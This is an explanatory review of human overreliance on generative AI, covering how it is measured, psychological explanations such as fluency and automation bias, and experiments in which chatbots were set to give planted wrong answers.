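# Overreliance on generative AI: why people accept wrong answers, what dependence does to skill, and what bans can change

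## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on generative AI means accepting AI output that is wrong. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT or the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, produce text, images or computer code on request. Their prose is just as fluent when its content is false, so a reader who does not already know the answer has few signs that it is wrong. Researchers ask why people accept such answers and whether steady use of AI weakens their abilities. Schools, courts and publishers have started to write rules on its use, including some outright bans.

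In an ordinary case from March 2025, an Australian marketing strategist got stuck at a Chilean airport and missed a conference because he had relied on ChatGPT's answer that he needed no visa, according to *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. He could have found the correct rule in a few clicks on a government website. Australia's foreign ministry now uses what appears to be the same story as a warning. In DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026), the assistant foreign minister told it alongside a survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30, a third of whom had used AI to plan travel abroad.

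### Reliance, trust and dependence

Reliance, as in the traveller's case, means acting on an AI's output, which others can observe. Trust is the attitude that one can depend on that output, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Trust and reliance often differ. An employee may distrust a tool and still paste in its figures because a report is due. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system whatever they think of it. For the same reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, warn that a high trust score does not show whether people relied on the AI at the right moments.

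Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right, and appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. These definitions predate the chatbot boom. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, described overreliance as users accepting incorrect outputs. Later definitions are broader. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, adds accepting incomplete outputs, and Ibrahim and colleagues add handing over decisions that a person ought to keep. Accepted wrong outputs are the easiest form of overreliance for researchers to count.

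Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance whatever the reason. The cause may be automation bias, which means following an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. It may be what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. It may also be a sensible guess that turned out to be wrong.

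Heavy use differs from overreliance. A programmer who asks a chatbot two hundred questions a day and rejects the bad answers does not overrely, while the traveller did, though he may have asked about his visa only once. Heavy use can lead to dependence, a lasting state in which a person does a task worse, or will not try it, without the AI. Someone could depend completely on an AI that is always right, and would notice only when it was unavailable. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" more broadly, for using AI more often than necessary and letting it replace one's own judgment and learning. That is harder to test, since somebody has to decide how much use is necessary.

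### A hundred answers

Suppose a user asks an AI 100 questions, and it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The user accepts 81 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 81 (appropriate reliance) | 9 (underreliance) | 90 |
| AI is wrong | 8 (overreliance) | 2 (appropriate reliance) | 10 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a user accepts. A user who accepts 8 of 10 wrong answers has a rate of 80%. If that user also accepts 81 right answers, they agree with the AI 89 times in total. A second user who accepts 87 right answers and 2 of the 10 wrong ones also agrees 89 times but has a rate of 20%, so the rate can't be worked out from total agreement alone.

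Researchers can observe overreliance only when the AI is wrong. When it is right, users who check the answer and users who don't will both accept it. To measure overreliance, researchers therefore need answers they know are wrong.

An accuracy of 90% is close to what people encounter in practice. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It found 85% of the answers accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, as reported in The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Google objected that the question set contained mistakes and did not resemble what people search for.

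If the AI improves until it gets 98 answers right and the user still accepts 80% of its errors, the overreliance rate stays the same, but the number of accepted errors falls from 8 to about 1.6 (80% of 2). The rate describes the user's habits, while the number of accepted errors is closer to a measure of the harm and also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many questions people ask. If the improvement leads the user to ask 500 questions instead of 100, the number of accepted errors rises back to 8.

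Better AI makes fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that mistakes become harder to detect as the output grows more convincing. Microsoft likewise warns product teams that rare mistakes may be harder to spot. The Google test lends this some support. As accuracy rose, the share of correct answers that their linked websites did not fully back up also rose, from 37% to 56%, which makes checking harder. Still, a user who accepted every error of the improved AI would accept 2 in 100, a quarter of the original 8. The remaining concerns are that a single error could do serious harm, and that people may bring more questions, and more important ones, to a system that is nearly always right.

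The table also shows that underreliance can reduce accuracy. If each question has one right answer and the user replaces every rejected AI answer with a different one, the user finishes with between 81 and 83 right answers. Accepting everything would have produced 90. The user loses nine right answers through mistaken rejections and gains at most two by catching the AI's errors, so a lower overreliance rate is no improvement if the user achieves it by doubting at random. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance.

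Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable if the AI is rarely wrong. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Microsoft's second review (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), takes up a distinction that Fok and Weld drew in 2023. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the accepted answer was right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person. In Fok and Weld's example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and goes with the AI, they have chosen well even on the rare occasion when it fails. An overreliance rate is outcome-graded, so it should not be read as a measure of foolishness. Strategy grading is hard to apply to chatbots because users seldom know how good the system is at the kind of question they are asking. For example, knowing that a chatbot is 91% accurate on general trivia is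 little help in judging how well it answers questions about Chilean visas.

### What researchers count

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of a procedure in which the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer.

The user's first answer matters. Suppose that, before seeing the AI's answers, the user had answered five of the ten questions that the AI got wrong correctly. On those five, the user kept the right answer twice and gave it up three times. On the other five, the user started out wrong and ended with the AI's wrong answer. The usual definition counts all eight acceptances as overreliance, but the AI's answer replaced a right one in only three of them. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure that separates out these cases, called relative self-reliance. Among questions where the person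 was right at first and the AI was wrong, it is the share on which the person kept the right answer. Here that is two out of five, or 40%. Nine of the 22 studies report this measure, while eight report plain agreement with the AI, which has the weakness already described.

Researchers also disagree on terms. Cabitza and colleagues say a person who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance.

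These measures suit an AI that picks one label from a short list, but they suit a chatbot badly, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. A conversation runs over many turns, and the user may never accept or reject an answer at a single moment. One long answer can be sound in its first paragraph and wrong in its third. People also ask chatbots for career advice or emotional support, where there is no set of correct answers to check against. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging outcomes instead of outputs, so that a person overrelies if they rely on the AI and fail to reach their goal. This makes it possible to measure overreliance in advice and writing, but the result can depend on luck. A traveller who gets correct visa information from the AI but misses a conference because the airline cancels the flight would count as overrelying.

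In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers so that they could count the errors. They had 77 people use the chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, then measured how much of the planted material affected the finished work. They also logged clicks, scrolling and pasting, because the finished work alone doesn't show whether a user weighed an answer and misjudged it or accepted it without checking.

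There is a separate dispute about how common overreliance is outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues considered the objection that the known harms were isolated cases. They answered that researchers lacked valid ways to measure the problem, and that slow harms such as lost skill call for action before proof is complete. The lack of valid measures explains why the evidence was thin in 2025, but it is no reason to think the problem is large.

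### Three harms and two kinds of ban

Accepting an error harms the person who accepts it, as it did the traveller in Chile.

Harm to skill is slower and can happen even if the AI never errs. Deskilling is the loss of an existing ability through lack of practice. A student who has AI write their essays from the start may never gain the ability to lose. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that doctors who follow an AI's suggestions could become worse at diagnosis, but they do not measure this.

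The remaining harm falls on other people, who may never have used the AI. In April 2025, a friend officiated at a couple's wedding in the Dutch city of Zwolle as registrar for the day. His speech asked whether they would laugh together, grow together and keep teasing each other, but it left out the declaration that Dutch law requires. In January 2026 a court held that no marriage existed, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT marriage vows ruled invalid in the Netherlands, court rules*. The court said that ChatGPT had written the speech. The couple dispute this in NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), saying that their friend wrote it himself and only asked ChatGPT whether the text was legally valid. Either way, the couple lost their wedding date. Another safeguard also failed, since a municipal registrar attended the ceremony and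 saw no need to step in.

An access ban, such as the school moratoria of September 2026, forbids people to use an AI tool. A content ban, such as Wikipedia's rule of March 2026, forbids people to submit or publish AI-written material, but can still leave them free to use AI in private.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Planted-error experiments, like the one by Liu and colleagues, come closest to measuring overreliance itself, because the researchers know which statements are false. But they are less realistic than everyday use. Liu's participants worked under time pressure and were told to use the chatbot. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

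In a withdrawal experiment, researchers let people work with an AI, take it away, and compare their performance with that of people who never had it. This is the direct test of whether using AI harms skill. But a drop in performance an hour later may not last, so it isn't enough to show dependence, which is lasting by definition.

Logs of real conversations show how people use AI when no experimenter has set the task. They can reveal scrutiny, meaning visible checking or challenging of an AI's answer. But they don't record checks a user makes in another browser tab, and usually nobody has established which of the AI's answers were wrong.

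Surveys are good for finding out how many people use AI and what they think of it, but much weaker for finding out what they do with its answers. Smartraveller, the Australian government's travel advice service, calls it reassuring that 82% of Gen Z are likely to cross-check travel information from AI. But that is a stated intention, and people who say they will check may not do so.

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a national ban or an outage, takes AI away from some people but not others. Natural experiments offer the most direct evidence of what a ban does in real life, provided nothing else changed for those people at the same time.

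Finally, case reports show that a harm can happen and often how it came about. They cannot give a rate, because incident databases do not record the cases where a chatbot was right, such as when it gave a traveller the correct visa rules.

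## Why people accept fluent answers: the psychological explanations

A person may accept a chatbot's wrong answer because it reads well, because the chatbot has been right many times before, or because checking takes effort. The answer's confident wording may also make the reader more confident in it, and its conversational manner may lead the reader to trust it like a well-informed friend. Psychologists have an explanation for each of these, and most of the explanations predate chatbots. Several can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about when people will catch an error.

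### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. According to the fluency account, readers get a slight feeling of ease from a sentence that is easy to read, and take that feeling as a sign that the sentence is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in clear blue or red and others in paler colours that were harder to read. The students judged the pale statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones more often. Colour has no bearing on whether such statements are true, so ease of reading probably caused the difference.

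The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement has a larger effect on how true it seems, about half a standard deviation in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the repetition effect as very robust, but notes that experiments on visual contrast have had mixed results.

Chatbot prose is easy to read in another way, because its words are familiar and its grammar is tidy. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) extends the theory to it. Fluent writing used to take time and effort, which gave readers some reason to trust it. Generative AI removes that effort, but readers trust the prose as before. In an experiment, 81 participants couldn't tell fluent AI fabrications from true texts, giving them average scores of 6.28 and 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment didn't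 test the same fabrications in clumsy prose, so it can't show that fluency was the reason. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) comes a little closer. Its evaluators got worse at recognising chatbot errors as the answers became more fluent and more plausible, but plausible errors are hard to spot however they are written, so fluency may not be the cause.

*Illusory implications* traces a rival explanation to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who held that people by default believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. If so, a tired reader would accept a badly written falsehood about as readily as a polished one, whereas the fluency account predicts that the reader would accept the polished one more readily.

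Even if the fluency account is right, the effect has limits. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught people to associate fluency with falseness, which suggests that experience can weaken the link between fluency and perceived truth. However, people who learned this association through colour contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. Information about the source can also override fluency. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people relied only on whether a statement came from an expert or a layperson, and pictures that should have made the statement easier to process had no effect. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* tested the hypothesis that fluency persuades most when it comes as a surprise after several difficult items. If that hypothesis is right, a chatbot whose answers all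 read smoothly would gain little credibility from the smoothness of any one of them.

### Automation bias and complacency

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996. It leads to two sorts of error. A pilot makes an error of omission by failing to act because no alarm went off, and an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. Chatbot users can make both. The traveller in Chile made an error of commission by acting on a wrong answer. If the friend at the Dutch wedding relied on ChatGPT's assurance that his speech was legally valid, he made an error of omission, overlooking the missing declaration because nothing flagged it.

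Complacency is the related habit of monitoring an aid too little. When an aid works, people who check it find nothing wrong, and as other tasks compete for their attention, they check less often. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught far fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not cure complacency.

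This account predicts that the overreliance rate for chatbots will rise as the AI improves. Users have a reason to stay alert when one answer in ten is wrong, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, they may have stopped checking by the time it appears.

People can also stop checking without ever accepting an error. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of patients who manage their diabetes with computer systems, calls this "cognitive disengagement". The system is reliable and patients are right to follow it, but they gradually stop interpreting and questioning its output, perhaps just through daily repetition.

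The comparison with a complacent pilot is imperfect because checking a chatbot's answer takes more effort. A pilot can usually check a cockpit aid by glancing at another instrument, while a chatbot user has to leave the conversation, find a better source and read it. Chatbot users' failure to check may therefore have more to do with effort than with attention.

### The cost of checking

On this account, people check when they expect the check to be worth the trouble. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays when

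*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong answer about a visa would cost a traveller $2,000, and checking the answer takes $2 worth of time and catches an error nine times in ten. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 0.1 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $180 on average, so the traveller should check. Checking is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below about 1 in 900. If the question is how old an actor is, and a mistake costs nothing, it is sensible to accept the answer.

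In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a cost-benefit account of when people check an AI's answers and tested it with maze puzzles. It predicts that people check more when the stakes are higher or checking is easier, and less when time is short. Shaw and Nave (2026) found partial support for this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. People rejected more of an AI's wrong answers when they earned money for accuracy and learned after each question whether they had been right, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

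People act on their estimate of *p*, which can be badly wrong. The traveller's mistake makes sense on this account if he thought an error almost impossible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when the AI gave an answer with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones (0.89 minutes against 1.05). The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, and they warn that this choice probably explains the reversal. Still, if people save their effort for answers that look doubtful, they will spend very little on a wrong answer that looks right.

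The cost account is therefore compatible with the other explanations. Fluent prose and a long run of correct answers could each lower a user's estimate of *p*, and so reduce checking, without making the user lazy.

### Borrowed confidence

A person who hears a confident answer may become more confident in the answer, which is reasonable if confident sources are usually right. They may also become more confident in themselves, which is harder to justify. Koch (2026) reviews evidence for both effects in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*.

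Li and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained surer of themselves when they later made decisions alone. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced this effect but did not remove it. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that phrases such as "I am sure" raise users' trust, as do longer answers, even when they are less accurate.

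People may rely too much on AI because they borrow its confidence and see no need to check its answers. If so, they would feel about as sure of a wrong answer as of a right one, which is what Shaw and Nave found when they asked for a confidence rating on each question. They would also check more if the AI expressed doubt in the right places.

People's high opinion of their own performance is weaker evidence, because people overestimate themselves without AI too. Fernandes and colleagues gave people logical reasoning problems from a law school admission test. Those with AI help scored about 3 points higher than a baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Normally the weakest performers overestimate the most, but with AI that difference shrank or disappeared. Koch suggests that people were judging themselves by the quality of the output, which the AI had made similar for everyone.

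Self-confidence can also make people rely on AI too little. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied 249 people and found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject good AI advice. Self-confidence seems to protect against overreliance but increase underreliance, so a designer who simply made users feel more or less capable would reduce one error and increase the other.

### Humanlike conversation

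Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human, and people do it on little evidence. In the 1940s, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding and empathy, a reaction now known as the ELIZA effect.

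Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that current chatbots provoke this reaction more strongly. Until recently, nearly all extended and relevant conversation came from people, so listeners learned to treat it as a sign of a mind. The researchers call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", like seeing faces in clouds, and suggest that it may persist even when users know they are talking to a computer. Users may then treat the chatbot as they would a friend or a trusted expert.

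It is plausible, but less well supported, that treating a chatbot like a person leads people to accept its wrong answers. A knowledgeable friend who gives the exact rule for a Chilean visa has probably looked it up or been there, and would probably hesitate if unsure. A chatbot can produce the same precise sentence without checking the rule or showing any hesitation. If this is why people accept its errors, they should accept more of them from a chatty assistant that uses the first person than from plain text with the same content. The classic evidence does not test this, because Heider and Simmel's viewers and ELIZA's users were not deciding whether a factual claim was true.

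According to Koch's review, Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck found that just knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had. These people may have trusted the advice because it came from a machine, in which case making chatbots less humanlike would not help much.

### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, combine most of these ideas into one theory. They start from the common distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In a well-known puzzle that shows the difference, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive System 1 answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. Checking that answer with System 2 shows that the total would then be $1.20,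 so the ball must cost 5 cents.

In dual-process theory, a sense of conflict or uncertainty brings in System 2. Shaw and Nave object that both systems are inside the head, while people now get much of their reasoning from outside it. They call this reasoning System 3 and define it as external, automated, data-driven and responsive to the user. Their theory describes several routes from a question to an answer.

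| Route | Path | On the bat-and-ball puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | The person answers "10 cents" |
| Deliberation | System 1, then System 2 | The person notices the conflict and works out 5 cents |
| Cognitive offloading | Own thinking, then the AI, then own thinking | The person sets up the equation, has the AI solve it and checks the total |
| Cognitive surrender | A brief look by System 1, then the AI | The person reads the puzzle, asks the AI and copies its answer |
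| Autopilot | The AI alone | The person pastes in the puzzle unread and submits the result |

There are also mixed routes, such as checking an AI's answer and then adopting it. In offloading, the person stays in charge of the reasoning, giving the AI part of the job and judging what comes back. A person who surrenders accepts the AI's conclusion without deliberating, and may come to regard it as their own. Shaw and Nave think a fluent, confident answer encourages surrender because it weakens the sense of conflict that would normally trigger System 2. They expect surrender to be more common under time pressure, among people who know little about the subject, and among those who trust AI.

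Automation bias, the older idea, means following an aid in place of looking for and weighing other information. It describes a way of thinking as well as its bad results, since a pilot can follow an aid this way even when the aid is right. Shaw and Nave therefore describe it too narrowly when they say that it concerns particular errors of omission and commission, while surrender is a broader disposition in which people stop deliberating.

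Their measurements do not separate surrender from offloading either. When a participant consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender and overriding it with the right answer as offloading. But a participant who studied the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing would then count as having surrendered, and one who already knew the puzzle and ignored the AI's answer would count as having offloaded, despite leaving none of the thinking to the AI. Shaw and Nave also predicted that people who surrendered would give shorter justifications, which would be more direct evidence that they had not thought the problem through, but the main measures were accuracy, use of the chatbot, whether people followed it, and confidence.

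It is also unclear whether the behaviour requires a third system. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) explains it with the original two systems and automation bias. Deliberate thinking takes effort, and students find that handing problems to AI works. Repetition then turns asking the AI into a System 1 habit, and trust speeds up the process. On this view, consulting an AI is like habitually consulting a clever colleague, for which nobody has proposed a separate cognitive system. The habit account also predicts that the behaviour will grow with use, which a single experimental session cannot show.

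The distinction between offloading and surrender looks more useful than System 3. A cockpit alarm gives a pilot a signal, but a chatbot can supply both the argument and the conclusion, leaving the user nothing to work out. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why students' retained knowledge declined with generative AI. It argues that calculators and search engines had no such effect because they left the reasoning to the student. This explanation is reasonable, but the study infers surrender from the pattern of results without observing how students reasoned. A simpler explanation is that students who skip practice learn less.

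So the evidence so far supports "surrender" as a name for a behaviour, but not as a new mechanism. Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that System 3 influences today's decisions at least as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with seven short reasoning puzzles cannot establish that.

### When deferring is reasonable

Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", although all of these explanations can make acceptance sound like a failure. They argue that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best available choice. Philosophers made a version of this argument long before generative AI.

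Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could gather the evidence for some of these beliefs but not all, and in some cases he couldn't understand it if he had it. He argues that a layperson can still believe such a claim rationally if they have good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was calculated.

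Other philosophers accept the conclusion but dispute parts of the reasoning. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence. If a reliable expert's word is evidence, it can be strong or weak, and people can give it more or less weight. Linda Zagzebski argues that believing on authority is compatible with intellectual autonomy and even follows from it, because a conscientious person who governs their own beliefs will see when somebody else is better placed to judge.

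Simple arithmetic shows how strong the case for deferring to an AI can be. Suppose a person would get 60 of 100 questions right alone and an AI would get 90 right, with their mistakes independent of each other. Both are right on 54 questions, only the AI is right on 36, only the person is right on 6, and both are wrong on 4. Deferring every time produces 90 right answers. A person who always knew when to overrule the AI would get 96, so better judgment can add at most 6 right answers.

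Hardwig allows for exceptions, several of which matter for chatbots. A layperson may refuse to defer when the expert has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. The layperson may have to suspend belief when experts disagree, and cannot rationally defer when there is no way to find out who the experts are. Hardwig's experts also earn their standing through long and systematic inquiry, among colleagues who can expose bad work. A chatbot user has at best a track record to go on, so trusting a chatbot is more like trusting an instrument than trusting a doctor. That trust can still be reasonable, but only within the range where somebody has tested the chatbot.

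His argument also changes what checking means. On this view, a traveller who compares ChatGPT's answer with the Chilean consulate's website is switching to a better authority rather than starting to think independently. The traveller's original mistake was to pick the wrong source.

### Where the predictions differ

The bias view and the rational view predict much of the same behavior. Both predict that people will check an AI's answers less as it becomes more accurate, because errors become rarer and looking for them becomes less worthwhile. Evidence that checking declines therefore cannot show which view is right. To call the decline complacency, a researcher has to show that people check less than the stakes and the error rate justify.

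The two views make different predictions about style. Once people know how accurate an AI is, the rational view says they should ignore the length of its answers, and should ignore a confident tone unless confident answers are more often right. The bias view predicts that length and tone will still persuade them. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This favours the bias view, though not conclusively, because length may be a fair clue for people who have no better one. Li and colleagues' result is harder for the rational view to explain. Deferring to a confident AI may be sensible, but the AI's confidence is no reason for people to trust their own judgment more once they are working without it.

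They also disagree about whether people stop following an AI once they learn it is unreliable. A rational user should soon stop, while a biased one will carry on. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this with AI assistants that argued for answers to scientific reasoning questions. The assistants were very persuasive, even when they argued for false claims. When participants received outside feedback on the right answers, an assistant's record affected how far they believed it, and they judged the assistants' accuracy fairly well. But their adjustment was far from perfect, so the result partly supports each view.

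In the same study's planned tests, assistants arguing for a true answer had no advantage over those arguing for a false one. Participants seem to have learned more from the assistants' records than from the quality of their arguments. Hardwig's layperson would behave in roughly the same way, but this works only if somebody supplies the record, and everyday chatbot users rarely get one. The traveller in Chile learned at the airport that his answer was wrong, but someone who accepts a wrong date or a misquoted statistic may never find out.

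## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave tested how people respond to planted errors. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Their measurements are useful even to readers who don't accept their theory of a third system of thought.

### Right and wrong advice on the same puzzles

Each participant faced seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball puzzle, all with a tempting wrong answer. Those with AI access could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey as much as they liked, or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification in both cases.

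In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked without AI and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 had access to a chatbot and solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants opened the chat only a little more than half the time, so these averages include many puzzles they answered without consulting it. When they did open it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the researchers were struck by both how much participants used the chatbot and how often they followed it.

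By a rough estimate, only about a third of the acceptances behind the 79.8% figure replaced a right answer. In the rest, the person would have been wrong anyway, since many people reach the tempting wrong answer on their own. The share has to be estimated because participants gave no first answer before asking the chatbot. The estimate assumes that wrong advice mattered only on the 52.8% of puzzles where participants opened the chat, and that they would have solved 45.8% of those alone. The overall drop of 14.3 points then means a drop of about 27 points on those puzzles, from 46% to 19%. The second assumption may be wrong, since people may open the chat on the puzzles they find hardest.

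Access to AI also made people more confident, with an average self-rating of 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher, at roughly 51%, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

Participants who scored one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but showed no clear sign of resisting wrong advice better once they had opened it. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would protect them.

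Shaw and Nave had the chatbot give the errors that people find most natural, so the 79.8% probably overstates how often people would accept an error that clashes with their intuition. But the test also made errors easy to catch, because anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two numbers, which is much simpler than checking a visa rule.

### Deadlines, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the AI on every puzzle except one, which they attempted alone. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy on that one from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, those under the time limit solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the AI was right, far more than people solved alone with unlimited time, but 12.1% when it was wrong.

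Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to make surrender more common, but the evidence is mixed. People followed wrong advice about as often with a time limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). In the pooled data, however, people under a time limit were less likely to overrule wrong advice and reach the right answer themselves.

The third experiment tested whether people would do better if they had a reason to care. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of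 the chatbot's errors. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

Rejecting AI advice more often can fail to improve people's decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one type of input, participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. This is partly because there was more right advice to reject. The paper's accuracy calculations imply that the AI was right about three times in four. If so, participants were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, rejecting about 28% of the AI's right answers and 39% of its wrong ones.

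Pay and feedback also raised accuracy without AI, from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one puzzle that Shaw and Nave's participants solved alone. On puzzles with wrong advice available, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other. The motivated group accepted fewer errors, but more of its members would have answered correctly without AI. The difference between the two drops could be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without AI.

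### How often the AI has to be right

A chatbot that is wrong half the time sounds worse than useless, yet people with access to one did slightly better in the first experiment than people without. Shaw and Nave don't calculate how reliable the AI has to be before access pays off, but their figures allow it. Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which the AI is right. Average accuracy with access equals accuracy without it when

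71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8.

This simplifies to 39.5*p* = 14.3, so *p* is about 0.36. Access to the AI raised average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. Allowing for sampling error alone, that threshold could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 46%.

Someone who copied every answer would be right as often as the AI, so they would break even at 45.8%. The actual break-even point is lower because participants rejected wrong advice slightly more often than right advice.

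The same calculation works for the third experiment.

| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

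The better people do alone, the more accurate the AI has to be to help them. With an AI that was right about half the time, the motivated group gained nothing on average, while the other group gained about 7 points. For experts, the AI might have to be much more accurate than that. For example, if a specialist is right 90% of the time alone, 95% with correct advice and 75% with wrong advice, the AI would have to be right more than 75% of the time to help.

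The calculation's main assumption is that people would consult the AI and follow its advice at the same rate however reliable it was. Shaw and Nave's data can't test this, because their chatbot was right about half the time for everyone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closer to testing it. Students discussed four questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong, and then a fifth on which it disagreed with them. When nobody told them the right answers along the way, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 90% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 89% of the time.

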